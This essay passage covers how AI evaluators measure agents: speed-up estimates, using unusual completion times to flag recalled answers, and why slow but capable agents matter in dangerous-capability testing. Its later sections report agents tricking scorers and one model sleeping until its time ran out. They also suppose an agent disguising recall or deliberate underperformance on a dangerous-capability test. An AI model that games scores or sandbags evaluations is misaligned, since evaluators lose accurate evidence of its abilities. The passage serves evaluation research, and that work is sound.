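In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12-fold, which is close to this figure. But the calculation is very sensitive to how much of the result labour accounts for. If algorithms must improve 2.5-fold, labour has to grow 3.7-fold when it accounts for 70% of the result, 6.3-fold when it accounts for 50%, and 21-fold when it accounts for 30%.

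Directly measuring the time people save has become harder. In February, METR (2026) reported that its measurements of time per task were unreliable for developers who use several agents at once. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour and each agent finishes one task, the developer's time per task could reasonably be counted as 20 minutes or an hour.

Even a reliable figure for today's pace wouldn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the finding as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then speed up without limit. More labour seems to have doubled the pace without a matching increase in computing power, which is evidence that a shortage of computing power wouldn't quickly cancel out the benefit. Computing power could still become a bottleneck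 later.

Faster model improvement also leaves outsiders less time to respond, as a faster attack does. Anthropic's models were improving at twice their earlier rate during METR's eleven-week investigation, so they improved as much in that time as they once did in 22 weeks. If an evaluator's assessments take as long as before, their results will go out of date sooner.

### Unusual times as a warning sign

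Testing companies use response times to look for answers that don't reflect ability. A student who solves a long problem correctly in five seconds may have seen it before, and one who answers every question in two seconds is probably guessing. Evaluators could check agents' completion times for similar signs, since an agent may recall a solution from its training data, find an answer file by accident or stop without attempting the task.

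Van der Linden's time equation gives a way to decide which runs are unusual:

$$z=\alpha\,\big(\ln t-(\beta-\tau)\big)$$

β is again the task's time intensity, and z is how many standard deviations the logarithm of a run's time is above its expected value for that agent and task. Suppose an agent typically takes 60 minutes on a task and α is 2. A correct eight-minute run then has a z of about −4, which would almost never happen by chance if the model were right.

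An agent can finish unusually fast without recalling the answer. It may have found a simpler solution, or the server may have been less busy, so evaluators should use token counts as well as clock time. Flagging fast runs also produces many false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs rely on recalled answers, and an evaluator flags every run with a z below −2. Even if that catches seven of the ten, it will also flag about 23 ordinary runs, and someone would have to read all 30 transcripts to find the seven.

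There is little evidence that completion times reveal when an agent's score is misleading. METR's staff look for runs in which an agent tricked the scorer, but METR hasn't published a test of whether completion times help to find them. In *AgentTime*, GPT-6 Astra sometimes slept until the requested time was up, which suggests that time is an unreliable sign of effort. An agent could do the same to make its run look normal when it had recalled an answer or deliberately failed a test of dangerous abilities.

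A more promising approach is to rewrite a public problem so that it needs the same amount of work but has a different answer. If an agent takes eight minutes on the original and an hour on the new version, and mostly fails the new version, recall is a likely explanation. The drop in success would be the stronger evidence, and the times would help show which of the original runs to examine.

### Slow agents that can do something dangerous

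A fast agent with no chance of designing a working weapon will fail however many times it tries. A slow agent that succeeds on 10% of runs and needs a week for each has a throughput close to zero, but ten independent copies have a 65% chance of at least one success within that week. If one success is enough to cause a catastrophe, the slow agent is far more dangerous.

A week after its account of faster but familiar attacks, the NCSC warned of a change in what AI can do. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats this as a reason for every organisation to reconsider its risks. The warning followed from the models' success on a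 task that earlier models had failed, though the NCSC also expects speed to matter, since it advises patching systems within hours.

Slowness is also easier to overcome than inability. Someone with more money can often rent faster servers or run more copies, and hardware improves every year. None of this helps an agent that fails because it doesn't understand the problem. A slow success in a test may therefore be an early sign that agents will later complete the task quickly.

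For the most severe risks, evaluators should still measure mainly whether an agent succeeds at hard tasks, with time limits long enough for a slow agent to finish. Once they know an agent can succeed, its completion time becomes important because defenders need to know whether they have minutes or days to stop it.
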